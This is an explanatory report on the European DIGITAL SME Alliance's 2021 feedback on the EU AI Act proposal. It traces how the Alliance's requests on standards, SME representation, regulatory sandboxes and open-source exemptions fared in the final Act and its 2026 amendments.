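# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's 2021 feedback on the EU AI Act proposal

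## The Alliance, the proposal and what was submitted

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance ("the Alliance") is a Brussels-based association of national and regional bodies that represent small digital firms. An SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act, a law on the sale and use of artificial intelligence across the European Union, and the Alliance spent the following months assessing how the law would affect its members. It liked the idea of one set of European rules, but worried that large companies would write the technical standards behind the law and that the cost of proving compliance would push small firms out of the market.

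Those views reached the public mainly through two documents. The Alliance first contributed to the *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021) from Small Business Standards (SBS), an EU co-funded association that represents SMEs in standard-setting. That reply also questioned how "regulatory sandboxes" would work. In these schemes, a firm develops and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The Alliance then presented its own position paper in October 2021. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026.

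### Whom the Alliance represents

The Alliance represents firms indirectly, through member associations and clusters. Linck (2020), in *Adopting AI for society and business*, a set of slides presented on the Alliance's behalf, counted 30 member bodies and more than 20,000 firms. Most of these firms sell software, IT consulting, security or industrial AI to other businesses. Many would be "providers" under the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on the firm that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In slides from 2021, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance set the size limit for its firms at 250 employees, or 500 in Germany, so its definition of an SME was slightly wider than the EU's. By October 2022, in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it claimed a network of 45,000 firms.

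The Alliance worked on AI through a Focus Group on AI, which it had set up with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The group was to study how SMEs adopt and use AI over time and to draft statements and position papers. By October 2021 it had more than 150 participants. When the Alliance asked them what held them back, they named access to finance, access to data and the difficulty of finding skilled staff. The 2021 slides also cited a September 2020 EU-wide survey of enterprises, in which 57% of firms named trouble hiring people with the right skills as a barrier to AI and 29% named regulatory obstacles. On regulation, the Alliance asked for clear, harmonised rules and "no over-regulation that kills innovation!"

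A smaller body, the Task Force AI & Standards, wrote the position paper on the AI Act. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *European AI Act, position paper issued by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance* thanks seven people by name. One of them, Emilia Tantar, is listed as affiliated with CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies later given the job of writing the Act's standards. Another, Stelian Brad of the Cluj IT Cluster in Romania, had spoken for the Focus Group on the day the Commission published its proposal.

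### How the proposed law worked

The Commission's proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and subliminal techniques likely to cause harm. Providers could sell high-risk AI systems in the EU only if the systems met detailed requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be disclosed, so that people knew they were dealing with a machine or looking at generated content. Other systems would face no new obligations.

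A system could count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU product law already covered, such as a machine, a lift or a medical device. A stand-alone system could also count as high-risk if the Commission had listed its use in an annex, for example hiring, credit scoring or migration control.

For these systems the proposal set requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, and obliged the provider to run a quality management system. It stated most of this in general terms and left the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider who follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Before sale the system also has to pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the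 requirements. A firm that cannot use the standard must show compliance in the assessment some other way, usually with more work and less certainty.

The Alliance gave two different accounts of who would carry out the assessment, which makes a large difference to a small firm. In April 2021 it wrote of companies going through a "self-assessment of conformity", but by October it wrote that a high-risk product would need an assessment "with a public body". The April description was closer to the proposal, which let providers of most stand-alone systems do the assessment themselves. Systems inside regulated products followed the procedures of existing product law, which often do require an outside body, but these "notified bodies" are commonly private companies that a member state has designated.

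### The feedback and its authors

After the Commission adopts a proposal, it invites comments on its Have Your Say website and passes them to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Those two institutions then amend and adopt the law. CEPIS's *Have your say* (2021), an early notice from a federation of informatics societies, gave 30 June 2021 as the closing date for comments on the AI Act. *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a consultation page from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, confirms that the date later moved to 6 August. The Commission had received 304 pieces of feedback by then, according to a law-firm briefing by Kirk, Righini and colleagues.

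A search found no entry in the Alliance's own name, so the evidence for its position in 2021 consists of the SBS reply, the Alliance's presentation of its own paper, and its posts from April and May 2021. The absence is a little surprising because a year earlier the Alliance had responded under its own name, in *Here's how the European Union can make AI work for SMEs*, to the consultation on the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy outline that preceded the proposal.

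The August 2021 reply is on SBS's letterhead, and its introduction is written on behalf of "SBS and AI experts". The link to the Alliance appears two pages later, in a sentence stating that "DIGITAL SME is providing input" on technical remarks, quality assurance and certification, the impact on innovation, and general remarks. Those four headings cover all the detailed comments in the reply. The reply doesn't identify who drafted which lines, but there are signs that more than one person wrote it. The main text complains that AI experts cannot agree on a definition of AI, while a footnote to the same passage states that OECD members had agreed on one in 2019 and that the Commission had largely adopted it.

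SBS announced the reply in a press release of 10 September, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which did not mention the Alliance. The reply is most safely described as an SBS position with Alliance input. The two organisations had a standing channel for such work, as the Alliance refers in *AI Standardisation Request* to a liaison between SBS's working group on digitalisation and the Alliance's Focus Group.

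SBS dated its publication to late August, some weeks after the feedback window had closed. It may have filed the text by the 6 August deadline and put it on its website afterwards, but this is unclear from the press release.

The Alliance's own paper came too late for the feedback window. It is dated September 2021, and the Alliance presented it on 12 October in a post headed *European AI Act* (2021). By then the draft was with the Parliament, and the Alliance said it would spend the coming months talking to members of the Parliament (MEPs), so the paper was more a lobbying document for legislators than an answer to the Commission.

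The SBS reply was one of hundreds, and the September 2021 paper entered a debate in which far larger organisations were also active. A later amendment that matches a request in either document is therefore evidence of what the legislators accepted, but not of who persuaded them.

### From welcome to warning

The Alliance at first welcomed the proposal. On 21 April 2021, the day the proposal was published, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Act* praised the Commission's "balanced approach", which regulated high-risk AI strictly and left room for experiments in sandboxes, where small firms could innovate "without fear of reproach". Brad promised that the Focus Group would keep working with the Commission so that regulation helped SMEs take up AI. The closest the Alliance came to criticism was a call for an even stronger focus on innovation.

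Four weeks later, on 19 May, the Alliance held a workshop for the Focus Group with Martin Ulbrich, a policy officer in the Commission department responsible for the proposal. Its report, also titled *European AI Act* (2021), has a section on "potential pitfalls". The Alliance listed compliance costs first but repeated the Commission's modest estimate of them without disputing it. Participants pressed Ulbrich harder on the definition of AI. They argued that the scope needed more work because some of the prohibited uses, such as surveillance, were possible with ordinary software that the definition would not cover.

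By the autumn the Alliance's emphasis had changed. It still called harmonised rules good news for small companies, since the alternative was a different regime in each country. But it now described the conformity assessment, which it had called a self-check in April, as "complex and costly" and said it might drive innovative products off the market. It also thought that relying on standards would transfer decisions to committees where SMEs had few seats. Finally, it raised a problem that its April and May posts had not mentioned. Small developers build on openly available algorithms and data, and the Alliance asked whether a person who publicly shares an algorithm would count as the developer of whatever others made from it.

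The Alliance's criticism in October more likely reflects members' close reading of the text, which was not possible on the day it appeared, than a reversal. The Alliance had already warned against one-size-fits-all measures in 2020, and the people involved overlapped. It also still welcomed the principle after criticising the proposal. According to the announcement of a Focus Group workshop on 9 March 2022, which StandICT.eu carried, the Alliance "generally welcomes" a European approach.

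### What they asked for in 2021, and what came later

In October 2022 the Alliance presented an open letter to the MEPs working on the AI Act. The Alliance reported in *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* that 60 companies and business associations had signed the letter, which it had drafted with the Focus Group over several months. The letter contained seven demands, which a campaign page, also headed *European AI Act*, sets out more fully. The table lists these demands separately from the 2021 feedback because they are easy to mistake for part of it.

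| Subject | SBS reply with Alliance input, August 2021 | Alliance's summary of its own paper, October 2021 | Open letter, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Narrow it; regulate by application, not by algorithm | Criticised as very broad | Not among the demands |
| Standards | Active SME participation; free access to the standards | Adequate SME representation | Active SME participation |
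| Conformity assessment | Count the full cost; avoid duplicate certification | Keep costs to a minimum, support SMEs financially, or both | General guidance and support for SMEs |
| Sandboxes | Explain who gets access and who pays | Not mentioned | Make them mandatory, with EU-wide minimum standards |
| Fines | Proportionate to size and limited for SMEs | Not mentioned | Adapted to small developers and providers |
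| Open development | Not raised | Protect it; clarify who is liable | Balance duties between large developers and small firms |
| Governance | At least 40% SME members in an expert group | Not mentioned | Have the AI Board monitor innovation as well as compliance |
| Infrastructure | Not raised | Not raised | Invest in European digital infrastructure |

The difference is clearest on sandboxes. In August 2021 Small Business Standards asked what exactly a sandbox was, and noted that the German version of the proposal used a word meaning "real-world laboratory". Fourteen months later the Alliance wanted every member state to have one. The Alliance also justified its demand for balanced obligations with a complaint it could not have made in 2021, that changes made during the negotiations were an effort to push responsibility from large technology developers onto smaller providers and users.

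The 2021 documents asked for stricter rules in some areas as well as lighter ones in others. The SBS reply called the disclosure duty for deepfakes "completely insufficient", because a company could bury the notice in its terms of business, and argued for strong regulation of such applications. It also asked why one of the proposed bans applied to public authorities and not to companies. It wanted lighter requirements on data, objecting that no real data set is ever "error-free" and "complete", as the draft required.

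### From proposal to law

The Commission had hoped the negotiation would take 12 to 18 months, according to the Government of Ireland's *Call for views in response to the European Commission proposal*, but it took more than three years. The member states agreed their version (the Council general approach) on 6 December 2022, less than two months after the Alliance publicised its open letter. The Parliament adopted its amendments (the Parliament position) on 14 June 2023. The two institutions then negotiated a common text, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties to follow in stages.

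On 19 November 2025, before the rules for high-risk systems took effect, the Commission proposed postponing them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal cited missing standards and slow progress in the member states, whose governments had yet to designate some of the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the member states' adoption on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

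Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. As of December 2026, more than five years after the Alliance warned about the cost of conformity assessment, the Act does not yet require any firm to carry one out.

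## Standards: who writes them and who can read them

The technical standards behind the AI Act did not exist in 2021. SBS and the Alliance wanted small firms to help write them, and wanted them to be free to read for any firm that needed them. The final Act gives SMEs a stronger claim to take part than the Commission had proposed, but it does not address the price of standards. Most of the standards are still missing.

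### How a standard gets legal force

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request for the AI Act in 2023, before the law was final, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the adopted text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects the standards must cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

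CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote on the text. Once a draft is finished, any interested party can comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.

A standard that passes the vote is published, but it has no legal effect yet. The Commission first checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then gains the "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must prove any breach. The Commission described this procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

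Standards are voluntary, but a large company can more easily do without them because it can pay lawyers and engineers to make the case that its system is accurate or robust enough. A firm of twenty people usually cannot afford to. The Alliance's joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* calls harmonised standards "the only clear path" for SMEs. For biometric systems, a provider that applies the standards in full may assess its own system, but one that does not must have an outside body assess it.

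### The requests of 2021 and 2022

In the August 2021 reply, Small Business Standards called for SME participation, arguing that SMEs had too few seats in the standards organisations and that the resulting standards would be impractical for them. It blamed research organisations, large companies, and legal and ethical experts for a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

SBS also wanted the new rules to build on standards that firms already used. It could not tell whether the quality management system in Article 17 of the proposal was new or could refer to ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 27001 (information security). Some small firms had already paid for certificates under both.

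SBS's most specific request was for SMEs to hold at least 40% of the seats in "the expert group proposed in Art. 57". It also wanted the EU to limit the seats of publicly funded research bodies, academia and multinationals, whose interests it described as opposed to those of SMEs. Article 57 of the proposal set out the membership of the AI Board, which would consist of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board could invite outside experts to its meetings, but the draft did not create an expert group.

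The Alliance returned to standards when the Commission was drafting its request to CEN and CENELEC. Its undated comments are probably from 2022, as they cite that year's EU plan for ICT standardisation. It again opposed writing standards from scratch and suggested building on existing ones, for example the ISO/IEC 25012 model of data quality. It worried that some of the tests used in conformity assessment would work only in theory or on data sets too large for a small firm to obtain. It also supported an "inclusiveness fund" that would pay for more SME experts on the committees. In a companion statement, *AI Standardisation Requests*, the Alliance asked the standards bodies to consult its Focus Group on drafts and to report on SME participation and the cost of assessments for SMEs.

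The Commission's standardisation request closely matches the Alliance's call for reports on participation. It requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of stakeholders, SMEs among them. The Commission has also funded activities that help SMEs and civil society take part.

### What the legislators changed

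The table compares the provisions on standards and stakeholder bodies. "Common specifications" are technical rules that the Commission itself may adopt when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

| Provision | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council general approach, December 2022 | Parliament position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | Presumption of conformity only | Standards should further governance that represents stakeholders, with SMEs named | Participants must ensure balanced representation of interests | Participants must seek to enhance governance with balanced representation |
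| Common specifications (Article 41) | Commission consults sectoral expert groups | Commission must also pursue the Article 40 aims | Commission also consults an advisory forum and other stakeholders | Commission consults the advisory forum |
| Stakeholder body (Article 57 in the proposal, 67 in the Act) | None; the Board may invite experts | Permanent stakeholder subgroup of the Board | Advisory forum, balanced between SMEs and other firms | Advisory forum with the same balance |
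| Member states' duties to SMEs (Article 55 in the proposal, 62 in the Act) | Nothing on standards | Nothing on standards | Foster SME participation in standardisation | Facilitate SME participation in standardisation |

The request for *SME participation* was partly met. It first appeared in the Council's drafts. Article 40 already listed SMEs among the stakeholders to be represented in a presidency compromise text, included in a Council working paper of 20 April 2022, and the Council's general approach kept that wording. The final Article 40, which Springlex reproduces, no longer names SMEs but refers to "all relevant stakeholders" and to the EU's general law on standardisation, which has its own provisions on SMEs. The explicit mention moved to recital 121, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, where balanced representation is to be "encouraged".

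The Parliament added the firmer duty, in Article 62(1)(d) of the final Act, which requires member states to "facilitate the participation of SMEs" in developing standards. The provision sets no budget or target, so a government could probably satisfy it with an information campaign.

The objection to *one-size-fits-all standards* did not lead to a rule on how to write them. The April 2022 compromise would have had the Commission ask for standards that were "easy to implement", but the final Article 40 requires only that they be clear and consistent. Small firms did get some relief in the rules on quality management. The proposal already let providers scale their quality management to their size, and the final Act allowed microenterprises a simplified version. The 2026 amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extends that option to all SMEs.

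*Reuse of existing standards* was partly met too. The Parliament position introduced a duty to take existing international AI standards into account, and the final Article 40 retains it. But the Commission rejected the most obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because it found that the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differed too much from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. According to the British standards body's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a firm can still use the new standard to extend its existing quality management system, and a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 system in place can use a mapping between that system and the Act's duties.

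The final Act dropped the 40% quota but kept the idea of a stakeholder body. The Council was the first to require one, and the Parliament turned it into an advisory forum. Article 67 requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, SMEs and other companies. If both splits were even, SMEs would hold about a quarter of the seats.

The forum now has 174 appointed members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, which does not give the SME share. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, another permanent member, announced 19 June 2026 as the date of the first meeting. By then JTC 21 had been at work for five years, so the forum had no influence on the early drafts.

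### Free access and the Court of Justice

None of the three institutions added free access to standards to Article 40 or 41. The pressure for free access came from a court case that began before the AI Act. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021, a few weeks before the SBS reply.

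The Court of Justice reversed that decision on 5 March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects and people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The judgment concerned a request for documents held by the Commission. The Court did not order the standards bodies to stop selling standards, and it did not decide whether copyright protects them.

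The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. On this reading, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay confidential, so the ruling does little to help a small firm prepare early or check whether a draft suits it. The firm can comment during the public enquiry, but the committee has settled most of the text by then.

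Firms were still paying for standards in 2026. The German standards body DIN listed its draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, and the online shop iTeh Standards sold the standard as a download. Both offers predate the Official Journal's citation of EN 18286 in October 2026. By the Commission's reasoning, anyone should since then be able to get the text from the Commission on request. The 2021 request has thus been partly met, through a court judgment rather than the Act itself. Requesting a document is less convenient than downloading it for free, particularly for a firm that needs several standards that refer to one another.

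The secrecy of the drafting remains in dispute. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

### Are SMEs under-represented in JTC 21?

Several groups have repeated the claim SBS made in 2021. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes committees dominated by large multinationals, often from outside Europe, in which SMEs have much less of a voice, but it gives no membership figures. The post draws on *European AI Standards*, for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing. Such interviews are good evidence of how AI companies experience the process, but they cannot show who holds the committee seats.

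In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee. This weakens the broad claim that industry dominates JTC 21, but the Commission does not break down the industry share by company size, so the figures do not show how many SMEs take part. The "independents" may also include consultants working for large companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients.

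Outsiders cannot easily count the committee's experts by affiliation. The committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission holds no official statistics.

There is also a good case that SMEs have a say in the standards. Any expert can apply through a national body, and the EU funds SBS to represent SMEs. SBS receives an average of €1.65 million a year in EU grants for all its standards work, more than the consumer, environmental or trade union organisations in the same scheme. It also chairs JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards SBS and the Alliance worried about most, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The group produced EN 18286.

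Although membership is open, small firms still have to pay for an engineer's time, and the work takes years. The Commission acknowledged that SBS and the other funded organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. National bodies also cast the final vote, so SBS can influence a draft but cannot approve or block it. On this evidence, SMEs have an influential representative in JTC 21, but it is unknown how many small firms take part themselves.

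### Late standards and a later deadline

By 2025 the more urgent problem was that the standards were not ready. In February the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October the Alliance published a report on the delays, which MLex summarised in *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*.

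In the joint letter, the Alliance wrote that only 15 of 45 standards had been published and that nearly half would probably miss the deadline of 2 August 2026. It asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules until August 2027 or until six months after the standards, guidance and sandboxes were in place, whichever came later.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described EN 18286, published in the summer of 2026, as the first standard in support of the Act, so the Alliance's total of 15 probably included international and background standards that the harmonised ones refer to. None of the 15 gave a firm the presumption of conformity, so the position in October 2025 was worse than "15 of 45" suggests.

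The Commission's proposal of November 2025 resembled the Alliance's request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that it would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Parliament and Council instead chose fixed dates, which postponed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and by 12 months for systems inside regulated products. The Alliance got a longer minimum delay than it had asked for, but no guarantee that the standards will be ready before the rules apply. Others had also called for a delay, including the OECD post, which recommended at least 12 months.

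EN 18286 appears to be the only standard so far that gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. For the other nine, including risk management, data and human oversight, a small firm still has to work from drafts or the Act's general wording.

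The amending law also provides for further standards to help firms that must comply with both the AI Act and product law. These are meant to lower costs, especially for SMEs. They are to build on the harmonised AI standards, so they will have to come later.

The OECD post estimates that a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. For a stand-alone system that must comply by 2 December 2027, the remaining standards would have to be available by June 2027 if implementation takes 6 months, and they are already late if it takes 12.

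## Regulatory sandboxes and room for early development

A regulatory sandbox gives a small firm a formal way to ask the regulator, during development, what the AI Act requires of its product, even while the standards are unfinished. The Commission's proposal let each member state decide whether to open one. The final Act requires every state to provide one and lets SMEs in free of charge, though they still pay for their own staff time. The deadline for the national sandboxes is now August 2027, only four months before the first high-risk rules apply.

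### How a sandbox worked under the proposal

Ivanova (2021), a Commission legal officer, explained in the June 2021 slides *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission had modelled its scheme on similar ones already run by financial, data protection and energy regulators. Under Article 53, as the Commission presented it to the Council on 12 October 2021, a company or public body with an innovative AI system would develop and test it for a limited time before sale, following a specific plan under the direct supervision of a national authority. Tests could take place in real conditions. Other regulators, such as the data protection authority, could join so that one project dealt with several laws at once.

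According to the presentation, there would be "no derogation" from the Act's requirements or from conformity assessment. The firm would gain clarity, because regulators had some discretion in how they applied the rules to its project. For example, a developer of software that ranks job applicants would still have to check its data for bias, but the authority could tell it which checks would be enough.

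The firm also remained liable for any harm it caused. If testing revealed a significant risk that the firm could not reduce at once, the testing had to stop. The authority would consider the firm's conduct in the sandbox when deciding on a penalty, but the proposal did not rule out fines. The Alliance was therefore too optimistic when it said in April 2021 that small firms could experiment "without fear of reproach".

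Article 55 of the proposal already gave priority access to the sandboxes, but only to micro and small enterprises, which under the EU definition have fewer than 50 staff. A firm with 120 employees is an SME but would have had no priority. The Alliance did not comment on this limit in its August 2021 reply or in its October summary of its paper.

Article 54 of the proposal would have let sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only to develop certain public-interest systems in crime prevention, public safety and health, and the environment. The final Act moved law enforcement to a separate paragraph and added energy, transport, critical infrastructure and public administration. Most of the Alliance's members sell ordinary business software, so this provision is of little use to them.

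### The questions of 2021 and the demand of 2022

In its August 2021 reply, Small Business Standards asked the Commission what a sandbox was, who would get access, who would pay for it, and who would cover an SME's extra effort in getting in. The questions concerned recitals 71 and 72, in the proposal's preamble. Article 53 explained what a sandbox was, and Article 55 partly answered the question about access. There was a real gap on funding, as the proposal did not mention fees. It also left the eligibility criteria, the application procedure and participants' rights and obligations to later Commission rules.

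The Alliance also suggested sandboxes as "one form of support" for firms facing certification costs, which it expected to be mostly consultancy and staff time. The sandboxes the Commission described offer advice and supervision, which may reduce the need for a consultant but do not cover the fees.

The Alliance's October 2021 summary of its position paper does not mention mandatory sandboxes, so there is no sign that it demanded them before its open letter of October 2022.

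### From an option to a duty

The table compares the three negotiating texts with the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Subject | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council general approach, December 2022 | Parliament position, June 2023 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | Optional | Optional | At least one per state, alone or jointly | At least one per state, alone or jointly |
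| Fee for SMEs | Not addressed | Not addressed | Free, apart from exceptional costs | Free, apart from exceptional costs |
| Priority access | Micro and small firms | SMEs that meet the criteria | SMEs and start-ups established in the EU | SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU that meet the criteria |
| Fines on participants who act in good faith | Authority considers their conduct | None, under the Act or other law that applies to the system | None under the Act | None under the Act, or under other law if its regulator took part |
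| Value of the results in conformity assessment | Not addressed | Authorities may take them into account | Presumption of conformity for the requirements assessed | Authorities must take them "positively into account" |

The Council and the Alliance wanted different things from sandboxes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Council's general approach gave member states more flexibility in setting up sandboxes and let firms test systems there without necessarily having to comply with the regulatory framework. The second claim overstates what the Council offered, which was protection from fines for firms that followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance.

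The Parliament introduced free entry for SMEs and the duty to set up a sandbox. Sandboxes were probably one of the easier subjects to negotiate. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement* reported in September 2023 that a deal on them was near after only two rounds of talks. The Parliament did not get the presumption of conformity it wanted, which would have made successfully completing a sandbox far more valuable to a small firm.

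The mandatory sandbox matches the Alliance's 2022 demand. The Alliance says on its website that it submitted amendments on sandboxes, which is evidence that it lobbied for them but not that its amendments persuaded the MEPs. The Commission had noted strong stakeholder support for sandboxes in its consultation before the proposal, so the Alliance was one of many supporters.

### The four questions under the final Act

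The current Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, keeps the Commission's basic design. In a sandbox, a provider develops, trains, tests and validates an innovative AI system in a controlled environment for a limited time before sale, under a plan agreed with the authority. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The provider can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully, and may use both documents in its conformity assessment.

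Sandboxes are open to any provider or prospective provider that meets the selection criteria, which Article 58 requires to be transparent and fair. The authority must decide on an application within three months. Article 62 gives priority to SMEs that meet the criteria but reserves no places for them, so an SME could still be turned away if the sandbox is full.

Member states pay for the sandboxes, since Article 57 of the AI Act requires them to give the authorities sufficient resources. SMEs enter free under Article 58, although an authority may recover "exceptional costs" in a fair and proportionate way. The Act does not define these costs, so small firms in different countries could be charged different amounts.

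Of the four questions, SMEs gained least on *extra effort*. No one reimburses them for the work, and their engineers still have to prepare the application, agree the plan, run the tests and answer the authority's questions. The Act requires simple procedures to limit this work, and authorities must direct small firms to other services, such as publicly funded test facilities and help with standards and certification.

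Article 57 also helps address the SBS reply's complaint that sending data to regulators could expose a firm's intellectual property. The Commission and the AI Board may read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and the authority may publish it only with the provider's explicit consent.

A firm is protected from fines only if it follows the plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance. The protection does not cover third-party claims for damages, and the authority can still suspend a project if the firm cannot adequately reduce its risks.

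### Published code and unfinished products

In October 2021, the Alliance asked whether someone who publicly shares an algorithm counts as its developer, a question about work that happens long before a sale. It asked the same about a product at the proof-of-concept stage, when a firm builds an early version to find out whether an idea works.

Researchers often post a paper openly and share the proof-of-concept code online, as the code-hosting company GitHub pointed out in its *Position Paper AI Act* (2023).

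The articles of the proposed AI Act contained no general exemption for research or for open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on. The definition of a provider applied "whether for payment or free of charge", but only to someone who meant to market the system or put it into service, so a prototype that never left the laboratory did not meet that test. Published code was harder to judge. Supplying a system counted as making it available on the market only in the course of a commercial activity, so a student sharing code was probably not covered, but a company that gave away a tool to attract customers might have been.

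The Council proposed exempting any research and development. The Parliament exempted research, testing and development before sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(8) of the final Act follows the Parliament's approach. A firm can therefore build a proof of concept and try it on its own test data without taking on a provider's duties, but the exemption no longer applies once the firm lets an employer use the prototype on real job applicants.

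The firm can run such a trial outside a sandbox. The Council's text allowed "unsupervised real-world testing" under specific conditions and safeguards, according to the technology law society SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Article 60 of the final Act keeps this route. The firm needs an approved testing plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more.

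The 2026 amending law from the European Parliament and Council extended this testing route from stand-alone high-risk systems to many regulated products, such as medical devices. For other products, including vehicles and aircraft, each member state may decide whether to allow such tests. The law also moved machinery into this second group, so a small firm that makes AI for factory machines now needs its government to allow the tests.

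The Parliament proposed an exemption for components released under free and open-source licences, which the Council's text did not include. Article 2(12) of the final Act exempts AI systems released under such licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the disclosure duties for products such as chatbots. Under Article 25(4), a supplier whose tool becomes part of a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. This does not apply to suppliers who publish the tool under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and has its own rules.

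In most cases, the answer to the Alliance's first question is no. If one firm publishes text-sorting code and another builds it into a hiring tool, the second firm is the provider. But the first firm is the provider if it markets its own code as a hiring tool, whatever the licence. The exemption is also narrower for businesses than it looks, because recital 103 excludes components that a firm monetises, for example by selling technical support, which is how many small software companies earn their money. Under the recital, transactions between microenterprises are an exception, and posting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

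Firms that sell low-risk systems have a similar worry, since a customer may turn the product into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, the customer then becomes the provider. The original firm must still supply documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small company can therefore avoid these duties with one sentence in its product terms. The AI Act does not settle civil liability for damage.

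Open-source groups also lobbied for changes. Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and others signed EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which compared how the competing texts would affect open development. The exemptions address a concern that the Alliance raised early, but organisations with much closer ties to open-source developers raised it too.

### A later start and doubts about capacity

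The amending law moved the deadline for the national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. By October 2025, the Alliance was already complaining about the lack of preparation. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti, listed sandboxes among the promised tools that make compliance possible and wrote that critical tools were missing.

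It is unclear how many sandboxes are operating in December 2026. Spain created one by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act was final. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes. There may be fewer than 27 even if every member state complies, because they can share a sandbox or join an existing one.

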